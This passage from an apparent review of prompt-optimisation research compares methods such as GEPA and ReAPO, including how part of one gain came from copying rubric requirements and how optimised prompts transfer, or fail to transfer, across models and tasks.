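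With GPT-6, by contrast, GEPA raised the score on the financial task from 0.704 to 0.844, a gain of 0.14. (The paper gives the higher score as 0.891 in one place, but 0.844 fits the reported gain.) Part of the gain came from the scoring rules, because the feedback described failures on each part of the rubric and GEPA's prompt copied requirements from it, including a fixed form for the summary. Removing that section of the prompt lowered the score by 0.035. Yang and Li attribute the other 0.105 to better instructions for the task, such as the order of the calculations. The whole gain is useful to someone who wants summaries in exactly that form, but the 0.035 is misleading as a measure of the model's ability at financial analysis.

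This result does not prove that free rewriting beats structured search on GPT-6, because Yang and Li discarded their structured searches on this task. During outages, the service relaying their requests had sent some to a different model, so they could not confirm that GPT-6 had answered the questions. The GEPA result also comes from only 20 test examples.

Their only direct comparison with random search used a simulator, which calculates scores by fixed rules instead of calling a model. Evolution scored 0.003 higher than random search on tasks where several parts of the prompt had to work together, and 0.013 lower on tasks where only one part mattered. Both differences are tiny, and whether they apply to real models depends on how well the simulator's rules match those models.

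Other tasks left far more room for improvement, even with a strong model. Dumitrescu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the prompts and to carry out business tasks with tools, and gave ReAPO and GEPA similar budgets. On scheduling meetings, the score rose from 44.0 to 70.0 with GEPA and 85.9 with ReAPO. On insurance claims, it rose from 57.3 to 90.3 with GEPA and 80.2 with ReAPO. On product questions, ReAPO raised the score from 83.7 to 92.6, but GEPA lowered it to 73.3. On routing customer requests, neither method found a better prompt. The large gains came on tasks with their own procedures, which even a model that reasons well has to learn from its prompt.

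Changes in the model service can also affect a search. Yang and Li ran one prompt on the same GPQA questions twice, 48 hours apart, and its score fell from 87.3% to 65.0%. The service later returned to normal. A sequential search is more exposed to such changes than random search because its evaluations are spread over time, so it may compare prompts that effectively ran on different models.

### Using a prompt on another model

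If a good prompt also works on other models, one search can serve them all. Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others. The prompts improved the score in 31 of the 49 combinations, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. Jev's prompt helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek's score to 17.6%, higher than any search on DeepSeek itself had achieved. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven. The researchers had picked the prompts by their scores on the same 559 test puzzles, so these results may be slightly too favourable.

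Transfer worked better in the GEPA study. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. About half of the 9.0 points came from HotpotQA. The transferred prompts still did better than those MIPROv2 had found for GPT-4.1 Mini itself, which raised its average by 5.6 points.

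Moving prompts to a new model can also change which search method's prompt scores higher. On PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's prompt scored 93.0 and ReAPO's scored 91.4. When Dumitrescu and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen3.5 9B, GEPA's scored 90.5 and ReAPO's scored 95.9. ReAPO's prompt contained explicit privacy rules, which Qwen followed more closely than GPT-4.1 Mini did. On other tasks, it was worth running a new search on the new model. On AIME, ReAPO's transferred prompt raised Qwen's score from 63.0 to 65.0, while a new search on Qwen raised it to 72.0.

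Prompts transfer less well between tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a prompt raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on the task used to find it and lowered them by 0.3 on four others, although two instruction-following tasks did benefit from each other's prompts. Lesort and colleagues found a similar limit within chess. Three models played short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, with their starting prompts and with their best puzzle prompts. All three had become better at the puzzles, but none significantly reduced its average loss per move compared with Stockfish's preferred move. Flash Lite's average loss went from 0.56 to 0.53 of a pawn.
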